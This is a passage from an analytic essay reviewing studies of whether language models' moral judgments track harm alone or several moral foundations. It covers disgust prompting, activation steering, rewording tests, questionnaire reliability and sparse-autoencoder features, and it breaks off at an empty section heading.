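The researchers compared the two scores using Spearman's correlation, which measures how similarly they rank the scenarios and ignores the distances between them. In every model family, scenarios with higher harm scores tended to get higher condemnation scores. The relation was usually clearest for the most harmful scenarios, where the models answered more decisively.

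Dyadic morality would predict this, and asking about each statement in a separate prompt was a good precaution. But the composite scores probably make the relation look closer than it is. Most legal systems punish people largely for the damage they do, so punishment ratings probably follow harm more closely than wrongness ratings do. "Consequences" is also broader than harm to a victim, and might include the trouble the man who ate his dog would have with his neighbors.

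More importantly, moral foundations theory also predicts a positive correlation, because both theories expect the cruelest acts in the set to score high for harm and for wrongness. Tak and colleagues calculated one correlation across all three kinds of scenario, which cannot separate the theories. To do that, they would have to compare purity scenarios with harm scenarios that had the same harm score, and see whether the model condemned the impure acts more.

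### Making a model disgusted

Tak and colleagues also tried to induce disgust in the models. They either prompted the model to pretend to be a person feeling disgust or steered it along a direction for disgust, which they found using texts labelled by emotion. Both methods increased condemnation, and harsher verdicts still went with higher harm scores.

What this means for dyadic morality depends on how condemnation went up. If the relation is roughly a straight line,

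$$\text{condemnation} = a + b \times \text{appraised harm}$$

disgust could raise condemnation by making acts seem more harmful, which would move them up the same line. That is how Schein, Ritter and Gray explain the link between disgust and condemnation in people. Alternatively, disgust could raise $a$, so that acts with the same harm score get a harsher verdict. With $b = 0.8$, for example, raising $a$ from 0.5 to 1 would change the verdict on an act that scores 3 for harm from 2.9 to 3.4.

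Tak and colleagues write that disgust mainly shifted judgments upward while preserving their relation with harm, which sounds more like a rise in $a$. If so, disgust affected judgments in a way that harm ratings don't capture. This reading is tentative because their planned test was whether disgust raised condemnation, not whether it raised harm scores by a matching amount.

Even a clear rise in $a$ wouldn't refute the causal claim as defined earlier, because that claim is about features of the act. In these experiments the disgust came from outside the act, and the act itself, a man eating a dog, stayed the same. A judge that normally goes by harm alone could be harsher in a bad mood, just as a tired teacher may mark every essay down by half a grade while still ranking them by quality.

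Another weakness of the prompting method is that a model may only be acting out the emotion it is told to feel. When Tak and colleagues told a model to be afraid and offered it a choice of payments, it wrote that the user wanted it to pretend, and tried to work out what a frightened person would choose. A model told to feel disgust could likewise draw on what it has read about disgusted people. A well-known line of psychological research has found that they judge harshly, though this effect is disputed. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that morally irrelevant text in a prompt can also change models' judgments, so some of the effect of a disgust prompt may not depend on disgust.

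Steering avoids the role play, but it can damage the answers. When Tak and colleagues steered a model strongly toward fear, it gave a confused response to a simple question, repeatedly asking what the question was. Milder steering toward disgust might just make a model more likely to agree with any negative statement. The researchers could test for this by adding negative statements unrelated to morality, such as "This scenario is badly written".

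### How both studies can be right

One model could produce both results, because the two studies used different ranges of acts. The dead-dog study used taboos that are supposed to hurt nobody, so their harm ratings probably didn't vary much. Tak and colleagues mixed scenarios like these with cruelty and cheating. A correlation shrinks when one of the variables has less room to vary:

$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

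Here $r$ is the correlation across the wide range of acts, $r'$ is the correlation across the narrow range, and $u$ is the spread of harm ratings in the narrow range divided by their spread in the wide one. The formula assumes a linear relation with equal scatter throughout. Suppose harm and wrongness correlate at 0.8 across all kinds of acts. Among taboos whose harm ratings have a quarter of the spread, the correlation would be 0.32, and with a tenth of the spread it would be 0.13. A study with a modest number of scenarios could easily miss a correlation of that size.

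In the same way, height predicts success in basketball well in the general population but much less well among professional players, nearly all of whom are tall. The taboo stories differ a lot in how offensive they are (most people find sex with a chicken more upsetting than a neglected grave), so botherness would not have this problem.

So the dead-dog study doesn't show that harm is unimportant to the models' moral judgments in general, and the *Sparks of Rationality* correlation doesn't show that harm explains their condemnation of taboos. But the range of acts can't explain everything. If only harm mattered, a model that rated eating the dog as harmless as taking the bus should also judge the two about equally acceptable. How high the ratings are is therefore more informative here than the correlation between them.

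The coverage claim also depends on how high the ratings are. If a model consistently rates an act 1 out of 7 for harm and 5 for wrongness, that act is a counterexample, however strongly the two ratings correlate across other acts. The correlation in *Sparks of Rationality* could hold even if several purity scenarios were such exceptions, since a few outliers don't remove an overall trend.

Testing the prediction claim requires comparing different kinds of act that have equal harm ratings, and neither study's main result does that. The dead-dog result comes closest, because botherness predicted wrongness separately from harm, but botherness is a reaction to an act, not a kind of violation. Neither study tests the causal claim directly, because neither changed the acts themselves, and neither tests the representation claim. Steering intervened inside the network, but it showed only that a disgust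 direction can affect verdicts, not whether the network represents cruelty and desecration as a single quantity.

### Harm in the arguments that models give

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) found only a weak tendency for models to give harsher verdicts when they talked more about harm in their arguments. We might expect a stronger tendency if models condemn acts because of harm. The study gave six models moral dilemmas in which breaking a rule would benefit more people than it hurt, such as pushing one person to his death to save five. Either alone or in a discussion with one or two copies of themselves, the models argued about each dilemma and rated how acceptable it would be to break the rule, from 1 to 7.

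The researchers then used MoralBERT, a program that classifies the moral content of text, to estimate how far each argument was framed in terms of harm.

| Condition | Correlation between harm framing and acceptability | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | −0.19 | 3.6% |
| In pairs | −0.16 | 2.6% |
| In threes | −0.16 | 2.6% |

All three correlations are statistically significant, but in a dataset this large even weak correlations can be. Knowing how much an argument is about harm hardly helps predict the rating.

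This is not good evidence against dyadic morality. Both options in these dilemmas involve harm, so an argument could focus on the man who falls from the bridge or on the five people who die if he doesn't. Arguments about the man should lower acceptability and arguments about the five should raise it, so the two effects would largely cancel out. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest that the small negative correlation comes from arguments that focus on the person sacrificed. A program could check this by recording whose suffering each argument describes.

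Keshmirian and colleagues think it is more likely that models and people respond to different features of an argument than that the automated measures are at fault. The measures deserve more suspicion, because the probability that a text is about harm doesn't measure how much harm the writer sees. A text can describe great harm in a few words, such as "He would die", or discuss harm at length and conclude that there is none.

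In the same study, a program that labels the emotion in a text classified 39% of the arguments that models wrote alone as disgust, against 19% of those written in groups, where the models found breaking the rule more acceptable. The dilemmas concern killing and sacrifice and involve nothing particularly impure, so the "disgust" label probably picked up general moral disapproval. A model may also be expressing general disapproval when it says that an act is disgusting or would bother it.

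### Whether the ratings follow the meaning

All of these results depend on the assumption that a rating reflects what the act is. Dillion and colleagues (2023) seemed to give that assumption strong support. They found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings and people's ratings of 464 moral scenarios from psychological studies.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that the model was following familiar wording. They reworded 30 of the scenarios, changing the meaning of each by altering a few words, sometimes only a letter. They then collected ratings from 374 Americans, who each saw either the original or the reworded set, and from four models: GPT-3.5, a small version of GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, and Centaur, a version of Llama trained further on people's answers in psychology experiments. The scale ran from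 −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical).

The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher on the original scenarios, but the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64 on the reworded ones.

| Original act | Reworded act | People's rating | GPT-4's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a shortcut during a marathon to win | Runs on the course during a marathon to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
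| Closes the elevator before an elderly neighbor can get in | Closes it before an elderly mosquito can get in | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Campaigns to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | Campaigns to free rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Sets traps to kill stray cats | Sets traps to kill rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Morgue worker eats his pizza off a dead body | Morgue worker removes pizza from a dead body | −2.82 → −0.44 | −4.00 → −2.52 |

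GPT-4's ratings changed by 0.42 points on average, and people's by 2.20. Llama's and Centaur's ratings changed by about 1.2 points, which is closer to the change in people's ratings, but not always for the same scenarios.

The last row matters most here because it is a purity vignette. GPT-4's rating changed by about 1.5 points, far more than its average change, so its ratings partly reflected the difference between eating off a corpse and cleaning up. But it still rated the cleaning up as clearly unethical. A researcher who saw only that rating might conclude that GPT-4 gives purity a lot of weight, when the rating may just be a response to "pizza" and "dead body" in the same sentence.

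People also made this kind of mistake, though much less often than the models did. On average, they gave a rating of 1.76, on the ethical side of the scale, to helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection. Presumably some of them read "into" as "across" out of habit.

All four models are old, and none of them reasons before it answers. A current reasoning model would probably take the mosquito into account. The failure still matters because some of the evidence on harmless wrongs comes from similar models, including Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o.

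Repeating the question would not have exposed the problem, because GPT-4 gave almost exactly the same wrong answer every time. Schröder and colleagues ran each query ten times, and its ratings of the honest marathon runner had a standard deviation of only 0.03. Models can also make the opposite error, changing their answers when only the wording changes. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes experiments in which four models' answers to dilemmas shifted between logically equivalent versions of a question, while people's stayed fairly stable. So a good test of a harm or wrongness rating needs to check that the rating changes when a rewording changes the meaning, and stays the same when it doesn't.

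### High correlations between crude ratings

Even a correlation of 0.95 or 0.99 with people's ratings is weaker evidence than it sounds. Of Schröder and colleagues' original scenarios, 16 describe good acts and 14 describe bad ones. GPT-4 rated every bad act between −3.47 and −4, from closing the elevator on a neighbor to shaking a baby so hard that it nearly died. Much of the near-perfect correlation comes from telling good acts from bad. Among the 14 bad acts alone, the average ratings that Schröder and colleagues published correlate at only about 0.55.

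A study led by Matthew Grizzard found a similar problem on a larger scale. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), 940 people rated 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations, and two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, predicted the average ratings. The predictions correlated highly with the real averages but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral acts as better.

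A model's ratings can correlate highly with people's and still be far from them, because correlation doesn't measure whether the two use the same scale. If a model's rating were always $M = a + bP$, where $P$ is people's average, the correlation would be exactly 1 for any $a$ and any positive $b$. With $a = 0$ and $b = 1.5$, an act that people rate −2 would get −3 from the model, and every rating except zero would differ from people's average.

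Grizzard also found that one model used only 9 different scores for the 60 situations and the other used 16, while people's average ratings took 57 different values. Part of this difference arises because an average of hundreds of people's answers can take almost any value, while a single answer from a model is usually a round number. But the models' scores also lost real information, because they were identical for situations that people saw as very different.

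Crude ratings are a particular problem when testing whether models judge wrongness by harm alone. If a model gave every bad act 5 for both wrongness and harm, and every innocent act 1 for both, the two ratings would correlate perfectly. But they couldn't show whether harm explains the difference between mild and serious wrongs, because the model would rate them the same. The prediction claim would also look true, since acts with equal harm ratings would have equal wrongness ratings, leaving no difference for impurity to explain. Before interpreting a correlation between harm and wrongness, researchers should check that it holds among the bad acts alone. They should also average ratings over several wordings, or use a finer scale.

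### Stories the models have already read

The dog story poses a special difficulty because it is famous. Haidt and colleagues published it in 1993, and textbooks, lectures and articles have retold it since, usually with the explanation that people find the act disgusting and wrong but can't say whom it harms. A model trained on this discussion could rate the act as bothersome, wrong and harmless without assessing it. Its ratings would then seem to confirm Haidt's interpretation of how people respond, when the model was only repeating it.

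This could explain the main dead-dog result quite well. It explains the correlation that Tak and colleagues found less well, because they used many scenarios and altered them to make models less likely to recognize them. It also doesn't easily explain why GPT-5 agreed to help, because the literature on taboos is about whether such acts are wrong and contains very little on whether an assistant should help with them.

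More general evidence suggests that tests using familiar material overstate models' moral competence. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes two experiments by Kilov and colleagues (2025). Models generally did better than people without expertise in ethics on standard vignettes from published datasets, and GPT-4o scored higher than them on four of five dimensions of moral competence. But several models did significantly worse than people on new scenarios that hid the morally relevant facts among irrelevant details. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, became much worse at identifying the relevant facts.

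Something other than memory could also explain that drop. The published vignettes contain little besides the morally relevant facts and often use loaded language, which makes them easier for a model to judge. The same is true of most taboo stories, which say in a sentence or two that an act is strange and that nobody found out. A model could condemn a story it had never seen because it recognizes this style.

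Schröder and colleagues' method would help to tell these explanations apart. A researcher could write that a family's dog died in front of their house, that they had heard dog meat was dangerous, and that they covered up the dog's body, cooked some pasta and ate it for dinner. This version keeps nearly all of the original words, but the family does nothing offensive. If a model still condemned them, its verdict on the original story would be little evidence about either harm or purity. If it condemned only the original, the researcher could move on to unfamiliar taboos, such as a family who have their late grandmother's skin made into a lampshade because she asked them to. If a model rated this wrong but harmless, in several wordings and with separate prompts for each rating, that would be much better evidence against the coverage claim than any number of verdicts about the dog.

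## How models weigh care against loyalty, authority and purity

Verdicts on taboos can show whether a model judges impurity wrong, but not how much weight it gives impurity compared with cruelty or betrayal. Researchers have mostly measured that weight with the instruments of moral foundations theory. Fraser and colleagues gave Delphi the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire in 2022. Delphi agreed with every statement in the agree-or-disagree half, so the researchers measured how consistently it rejected mild opposites of those statements, such as "I am rarely proud of my country's history". Care and fairness scored highest, followed by authority, purity and loyalty.

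Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave the questionnaire to Google's PaLM and several versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. They compared each model with groups of people by adding up the differences in score across the five foundations. DaVinci2, a version of GPT-3, differed from the conservatives in an anonymous online sample by 1.23 points and from the liberals by 4.03. Its scores were still highest for fairness and care, but they were fairly even across the five foundations, as conservatives' scores are.

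Newer chatbots' moral judgments look more like those of liberals. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had 21 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, rate 116 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes from 0 to 4. On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than a representative sample of Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity less harshly. Almost every company's larger, more capable models were further from the American averages than its other models.

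The gap was largest for loyalty. Kirgis suggests that these vignettes may set loyalty against honesty, which developers train models to value. For example, a former general who says publicly that he would never buy an American product is disloyal, but he may also be being honest.

### Where purity falls

*MM-MoralBench* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses Americans' average ratings of the vignettes as a baseline for the models. The averages were 2.81 for purity, 2.80 for fairness, 2.79 for care, 2.34 for authority and 1.99 for loyalty.

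In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues had six chatbots rate 90 of the vignettes five times each. Purity ratings averaged 2.74 for Mistral, 2.58 for Grok 3 and 2.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Loyalty ratings fell much further below the human average, to 1.42 for Gemini, 1.30 for GPT-4 and 1.19 for Claude. These models therefore give loyalty much less weight than people do, and purity only somewhat less. The human averages cover a slightly different set of vignettes, so small differences between models and people mean little.

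Purity ratings can also vary widely around their average. The most common purity rating from both Grok 3 and Mistral was 4, the maximum, so they must have rated some purity vignettes quite leniently.

Comparing models with Americans doesn't show how they compare with people in general. In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) had open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families answer the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-2) as if they were people from 19 cultures. Real people's answers varied considerably between cultures, particularly on authority, loyalty and purity. Llama 3.1 8B's answers were much more uniform, and Mistral 7B's differed significantly between cultures on only two of the 36 items. Qwen 2.5 7B, however, distinguished between cultures on 34 items.

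Münker also reports each model's average distance from the human scores, which ranges from 0.82 for Qwen 2.5 7B to 3.49 for Mistral 7B. These figures are hard to interpret because one model's distance for Japan is 4.34, and two averages on a scale from 1 to 5 can't differ by more than 4.

### Choosing the worse of two violations

Wasson and colleagues tested whether models rank violations consistently. Suppose a model picks cruelty as worse than betrayal, betrayal as worse than desecration, and desecration as worse than cruelty. No set of wrongness scores could produce those three choices. Such a cycle would count equally against the view that harm alone determines the model's verdicts and the view that several foundations add up to one overall score, because either would put the violations in a consistent order.

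The researchers took vignettes for seven kinds of violation (care splits into physical and emotional, and liberty is included) at six levels of severity. Seven kinds give 21 pairs at each level. With five models and both orders of presentation, this gave 60 sets of 21 first-token probabilities, which the researchers compared with three models of consistent choice:

- The weak utility model requires a single ranking that the language model follows with a probability of at least 0.5 in every pair.
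- The high certainty model requires a probability of at least 0.9.
- The general random utility model allows the language model to switch between rankings, as long as each one is consistent.

The last of these has a testable consequence. If $P_{xy}$ is the probability of calling $x$ worse than $y$, then for any three violations

$$P_{xy} + P_{yz} - P_{xz} \le 1$$

This holds because any ranking that puts $x$ above $y$ and $y$ above $z$ must also put $x$ above $z$. A language model that always chose $x$ over $y$ and $y$ over $z$, but chose between $x$ and $z$ at random, would break the rule, since $1 + 1 - 0.5 = 1.5$, but would still satisfy the weak utility model. This inequality isn't a complete test when there are seven violations to rank, so the researchers checked whether each set of probabilities could be a weighted average of the 5,040 possible rankings.

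| Language model (12 sets each) | Weak utility | High certainty | Random utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total (of 60) | 36 | 8 | 13 |

Passing the weak test in 36 of 60 sets is much better than chance, since a model that chose at random within each pair would produce a consistent ranking only 0.24% of the time. But a model can also pass without making any moral judgment. Suppose the pairs always list cruelty before desecration and desecration before cheating. A model that always picks the first option will produce a consistent ranking, but that ranking will reverse when the researchers swap the order within each pair.

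Gemini's ranking almost reversed when the pairs were reversed. At the fifth level of severity, its original ranking from worst to least bad was physical care, purity, emotional care, liberty, fairness, authority and loyalty. With the pairs reversed, it was loyalty, authority, fairness, emotional care, liberty, purity and physical care. GPT-5.2 was the steadiest model, with the same ranking (or the same inconsistencies) in both orders at three of the six levels. DeepSeek did so at one level, and the other three models did so at none.

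### Purity has no stable place

Physical care ranked first or second in 28 of the 36 rankings, while authority and loyalty were the bottom two in 20. Purity ranked first in five and last in five. The order of the pairs explains some of this variation, but GPT-5.2's rankings suggest that much of it depends on which purity violation the model is shown.

| Purity vignette | Human rating (0–4) | GPT-5.2's rank among seven, in each order |
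|---|---|---|
| Drunk elderly man offers oral sex to anyone in a bar | 3.4 | 5th, 6th |
| Woman has sex with a recently deceased loved one | 3.3 | 1st, 1st |
| Morgue worker eats pizza off a dead body | 3.2 | 2nd, 2nd |
| Man has sex with a frozen chicken, then cooks it | 3.0 | 2nd, 1st |
| Gay man offers sex to anyone who buys him a drink | 2.6 | 6th, 7th |

(The remaining purity vignette, about a man watching bestiality on his phone, is missing because GPT-5.2's choices at that level formed no consistent ranking.)

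GPT-5.2 ranked the corpses and the chicken among the worst violations and the offers of sex between adults among the mildest. DeepSeek's rankings were similar but less extreme, with the chicken in the middle. People rated the drunk man's offer as harshly as anything on this list, so the models differ from the human sample mostly about casual sex. Post-training may partly explain this, since developers have good reason to discourage models from condemning a gay man for propositioning people in a gay bar. The low purity scores that Kirgis found may have a similar cause, but we can't tell from averages for a whole foundation.

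This pattern fits Gray and colleagues' complaint that "purity" lumps together things with little in common. It also counts against the claim that these models lack a concern with bodily degradation, because they ranked that part of purity highly.

### Averaging produces a tidy hierarchy

Studies of language models usually average over many questions, and Wasson and colleagues show that this can hide inconsistency. When they averaged each model's probabilities over the six levels and both orders, four of the five language models satisfied both the weak utility and the random utility models, and all four put physical care first and loyalty last. Gemini's average satisfied the random utility model even though none of its 12 sets did. When every set satisfies the random utility model, the average does too, because averaging mixtures of rankings gives another mixture of rankings.

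The average rankings for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok don't match the ranking in any of the individual sets that were averaged. Wasson and colleagues say the same of GPT-5.2, but in their detailed results its ranking at the fourth level of severity matches its average ranking in both orders, so its hierarchy is at least partly real.

Averaging over the two orders is also a sensible way to cancel a preference for one position. The bigger problem, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the vignettes differ in severity. The table compares the average rankings with the average human rating of the six vignettes of each kind.

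| Violation | Average human rating | GPT-5.2 and Gemini | DeepSeek | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical care | 3.15 | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| Purity | 3.13 | 2nd | 3rd | 3rd |
| Emotional care | 3.00 | 5th | 5th | 6th |
| Fairness | 2.97 | 4th | 4th | 4th |
| Liberty | 2.65 | 3rd | 2nd | 2nd |
| Authority | 2.50 | 6th | 6th | 5th |
| Loyalty | 2.10 | 7th | 7th | 7th |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini have the same top two and bottom two as the human ratings, in the same order. A model that ranked these acts only by how bad Americans find them, giving no special weight to care, would also put physical care first and loyalty last.

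The models' ranking differs from the human one mainly in the middle, where the models put liberty higher and emotional care lower. This doesn't fit the usual summary that models put care first. They take cruelty to animals seriously (five of the six physical care vignettes are about animals), but treat mocking someone's weight or disability as less serious than controlling a wife or a son. Someone who judges by harm could easily agree, since a man who stops his wife from leaving the house probably does more harm than a boy who laughs at a stranger.

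### Relabelling other violations as care

Some evidence seems to show that models treat other kinds of wrongdoing as harm or unfairness. Yan and colleagues used GPT-4o to expand the vignettes into 1,160 scenarios and turned each into a picture with a speech bubble. They asked models that can process images which foundation the speaker was violating, with "not morally wrong" as another option. The models often labelled violations of loyalty, authority and purity as violations of care or fairness.

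Dyadic morality would predict something like this, because it holds that people who condemn disloyalty also see a victim. But the models also often called these scenarios not morally wrong, which the theory doesn't predict, and labelling a betrayal "unfair" isn't the same as seeing harm in it. Yan and colleagues blame training data that overemphasizes harm and individual rights, which would make care and fairness the default labels.

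The comparison also favors people, because the designers of the original vignettes dropped any that too few people classified as intended. No such filter helped the models, and turning a sentence into a picture with dialogue can change what seems wrong about it. The benchmark dates from 2024, but purity is still difficult for the newer models in a later version. Averaged over three tasks, GPT-5 scored 91% on fairness and 64% on purity.

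### Breaking the law rated worse than killing

In *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026) report that one model sometimes rated breaking a rule as more wrong than killing. Their experiment used 12,000 conversations with GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In each, the user mentioned a profession once, discussed ordinary work problems without taking a moral position, and then asked how wrong a single act was, from 0 to 100. The experiment covered 20 professions and 10 acts, such as killing, cheating and breaking the law.

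GPT-4.1-mini rated breaking the law as worse than killing when the user had certain jobs, including judge, debt collector and casino pit boss. Its average rating for breaking the law varied by 36 points across professions, and profession accounted for 62% of the variation in those ratings. Gemini's ratings for breaking the law varied by 22 points, but it rated killing at about 99.5 regardless of the user's profession.

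This seems to be the opposite of relabelling everything as care. A model judging by harm alone would be unlikely to rank breaking the law, which includes jaywalking, as worse than killing. But the acts were short phrases without context, so GPT-4.1-mini may have interpreted killing as self-defense for one user and breaking the law as serious crime for another. It may also have answered as it expected a judge or debt collector to answer. The researchers didn't ask for harm ratings, so they can't rule out that perceived harm also changed with the user's profession. The result does show that a model's priorities can depend on who seems to be asking, which a single questionnaire score would miss.

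### Do the questionnaires measure anything stable?

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) tested the original questionnaire on 17 models. When they reversed the order of the answer options, between 40% and 72% of a model's answers stayed the same.

Models seemed to change their answers for different reasons. Qwen 2.5 72B kept 97% of its answers when the researchers changed a colon at the end of the prompt to a question mark, but only 47% when they reversed the options, so the order clearly affected it. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 67% after the first change and 62% after the second, which suggests that its answers varied a lot whatever the researchers changed. The measure is also strict, because it counts a move from 4 to 5 as a change, the same as a move from 0 to 5. Averages over the six items for each foundation are probably steadier than the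 individual answers.

Models kept between 41% and 85% of their answers when the items were reworded, and most models were within the normal range for the 144 people who answered both versions.

More seriously, the models' questionnaire scores didn't predict the advice they gave. Jung and colleagues asked models for advice on 227 everyday dilemmas and had GPT-4o judge whether the advice favored a given moral foundation. For all five foundations, the correlation between scores and advice was weak or negative.

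This is weaker evidence against the questionnaire than it sounds. The comparison included only 16 models, so a correlation would have to be about 0.5 to be statistically significant. The models' advice was also too similar for any score to predict much. For example, 14 of the 16 favored purity in 49% to 57% of dilemmas, a range not much wider than the variation between runs of the same model. Some of the dilemmas also test purity poorly. In one, a family friend refuses to shower, and confronting her counts as the purity answer, although anyone who finds the smell unpleasant might choose to do that.

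Abdulhai and colleagues found that prompts that raised DaVinci2's score on one foundation relative to the others also changed how much it offered to give to charity. It offered an average of $145 with the loyalty prompt and $88 with the care prompt. But it offered only $24 when told it was politically conservative, even though conservatives tend to score high on loyalty. The donations may therefore have depended on the wording of each prompt rather than the foundation scores. The prompt that raised purity most was "You believe that some people are more important than others", which has no obvious connection to purity. Either DaVinci2 was answering somewhat haphazardly or its purity score was measuring something else.

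Ratings of the vignettes seem steadier. Oliver and colleagues measured agreement between their five repetitions on a scale where 1 is perfect. Across the six chatbots, agreement ranged from 0.60 to 0.90 for purity but only from 0.05 to 0.57 for loyalty. Purity probably scored higher partly because the models rated some acts very harshly and others fairly leniently, and widely spaced ratings are more likely to stay in the same order. The researchers also used the same instructions every time and told the models that their answers should reflect consistent patterns of reasoning, so real users would probably see less stability.

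### What a high weight on care shows

A model could consistently favor care over loyalty, authority and purity without judging by harm alone, and so could a human liberal. The models' lenient ratings of disloyalty don't settle the question either. A model may excuse a mayor who praises a neighboring town because it sees no victim, or because it gives loyalty little weight.

Models can also give purity a low weight without ignoring it. Three chatbots tested by Oliver and colleagues gave purity violations an average of 2.4 to 2.7 out of 4, whereas most of the models in Kirgis's study rated breaches of ordinary social norms at about zero. If a model rated those purity violations as no more harmful than the breaches of social norms, that would count against the coverage claim, but neither study collected harm ratings.

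The most informative choices are those where a model judges an apparently victimless act to be worse than one with a victim. GPT-5.2 judged a man who has sex with a frozen chicken to be worse than a girl who laughs when she learns that her friend's father is the school janitor, whichever act was presented first. If GPT-5.2 judges by harm alone, it must rate the man's act as more harmful. Researchers could check this by asking which act is more harmful, in separate conversations and in both orders. If GPT-5.2 picked the girl's laughter as more harmful but still called the man's act morally worse, that would be evidence against the prediction claim, however highly it ranks care overall. Researchers would also need to control for how odd the chicken story is.

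## Whether models represent the moral foundations separately

When GPT-5.2 judges sex with a frozen chicken to be worse than laughing at a janitor's job, its answer doesn't show whether it compared two amounts of harm or weighed two different concerns. Some researchers have therefore looked for the moral foundations inside models with publicly available weights. The representation claim would be true of such a model if it represented cruelty, treason and desecration as amounts of a single quantity, harm.

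Yu and colleagues examined the base and post-trained versions of seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They think their results support pluralism, the view that morality has several independent parts. The measurements are useful, but they support pluralism much less than they seem to.

### Finding a direction for each foundation

Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to expand the Moral Foundations Vignettes to about 200 stories per foundation, plus a similar number about breaches of ordinary social norms. People who rated a sample of the moral stories judged the acts in the new ones about as wrong as those in the originals (3.31 versus 3.45 out of 5). The direction $v_k$ for foundation $k$ is the model's average activation over that foundation's stories minus its average over the social-norm stories, scaled to length one.

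A direction built this way will always separate, on average, the vignettes used to build it, so the researchers tested the directions on Reddit posts that human readers had labelled by foundation. They gave the model only the text of each post and scored the post by how far the model's activations pointed along $v_k$. If the purity direction picks up purity and not some quirk of the vignettes, posts about purity should score higher on it than non-moral posts.

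To compare the two groups of scores, they used a standardized distance:

$$\tilde{W} = \frac{W_1}{\sigma}$$

Here $W_1$ is how far one group's scores would have to shift, on average, to match the other group's, and $\sigma$ is the typical spread within a group. All five foundations were separable from non-moral posts in each of the seven base models, with distances from 0.16 to 0.71.

These distances are modest. If both groups of scores follow bell curves of equal width, the chance that a random post about the foundation outscores a random non-moral post is

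$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tilde{W}}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That gives 55% for a distance of 0.16 and 69% for 0.71, when guessing would give 50%. The directions do carry over from the vignettes to ordinary writing, but the groups overlap heavily. Some overlap is unsurprising, since a Reddit argument about loyalty doesn't look much like a one-sentence story that begins "You see".

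The perfect count is also weaker evidence than it seems, because each distance comes from the layer where it was largest, among the layers where the two groups scored in the expected order. With dozens of layers to choose from, some positive distance was almost inevitable. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, posts about fairness and purity scored lower than non-moral posts near the end of the network, where the signal was strongest.

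### Breaking the directions into features

One direction can combine many things. To take the directions apart, Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on four of the models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of features:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

In this sum, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how strongly the feature is present, and $b$ is a constant. The dictionary for the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B had about 131,000 features, of which 64 were active for any one token. Because so few are active at once, each feature tends to have a narrower meaning than a whole direction.

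For each foundation, the researchers picked the features whose directions were closest to the foundation's direction. GPT-5.1 then described the web pages that activated each feature most strongly, and experts in moral foundations theory checked the descriptions.

Some features fit the foundation they were assigned to. For example, one care feature responded to graphic accounts of suffering, such as maggots eating rabbits alive. But one authority feature responded to job titles like "assistant professor", and one purity feature responded to notes on how the body breaks down a drug. Neither seems to involve a moral concern. Many of the features seem to represent topics that tend to come up alongside a foundation, so the directions may partly represent those topics too.

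### Steering the answers

A direction might be readable in a network without affecting anything the model writes. To test for an effect, Yu and colleagues added each direction to the activations at seven strengths, from −20% to 20% of the activations' usual size, while the model answered the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire. They calculated the average answer from the probabilities of the options 1 to 5:

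$$S = \sum_{t=1}^{5} t \, p(t)$$

They then looked for a layer where the score for the matching foundation rose in a nearly straight line as the push got stronger. They found one for 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation. The exceptions were care and authority in the post-trained Qwen3-30B. Pushes of this size did little damage to the models' general abilities. None of the 11 models they checked lost more than 2.25 percentage points on a standard knowledge test.

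The size of the effect varied widely in the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B, where the slope was 0.239 for care and 0.187 for purity but only 0.081 for loyalty and 0.041 for authority. When the researchers steered with the ten nearest dictionary features instead, the slope for authority rose to 0.234, so the model could respond to authority. Their explanation, which is plausible but speculative, is that post-training makes obedience and helpfulness part of what the model treats as normal, and that subtracting social norms removes much of the authority direction.

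Steering gives better evidence than separation that the directions affect the model's output. However, steering that only made high numbers more likely would also raise the score, and picking the best of many layers makes a straight line easier to find. Steering along random directions would show how often such results occur by chance.

A more serious gap for the question of harm is that each steering run was scored only on the foundation it targeted. We don't know whether steering a model toward care also changed its answers about purity, which the two theories would disagree about.

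### What post-training changed

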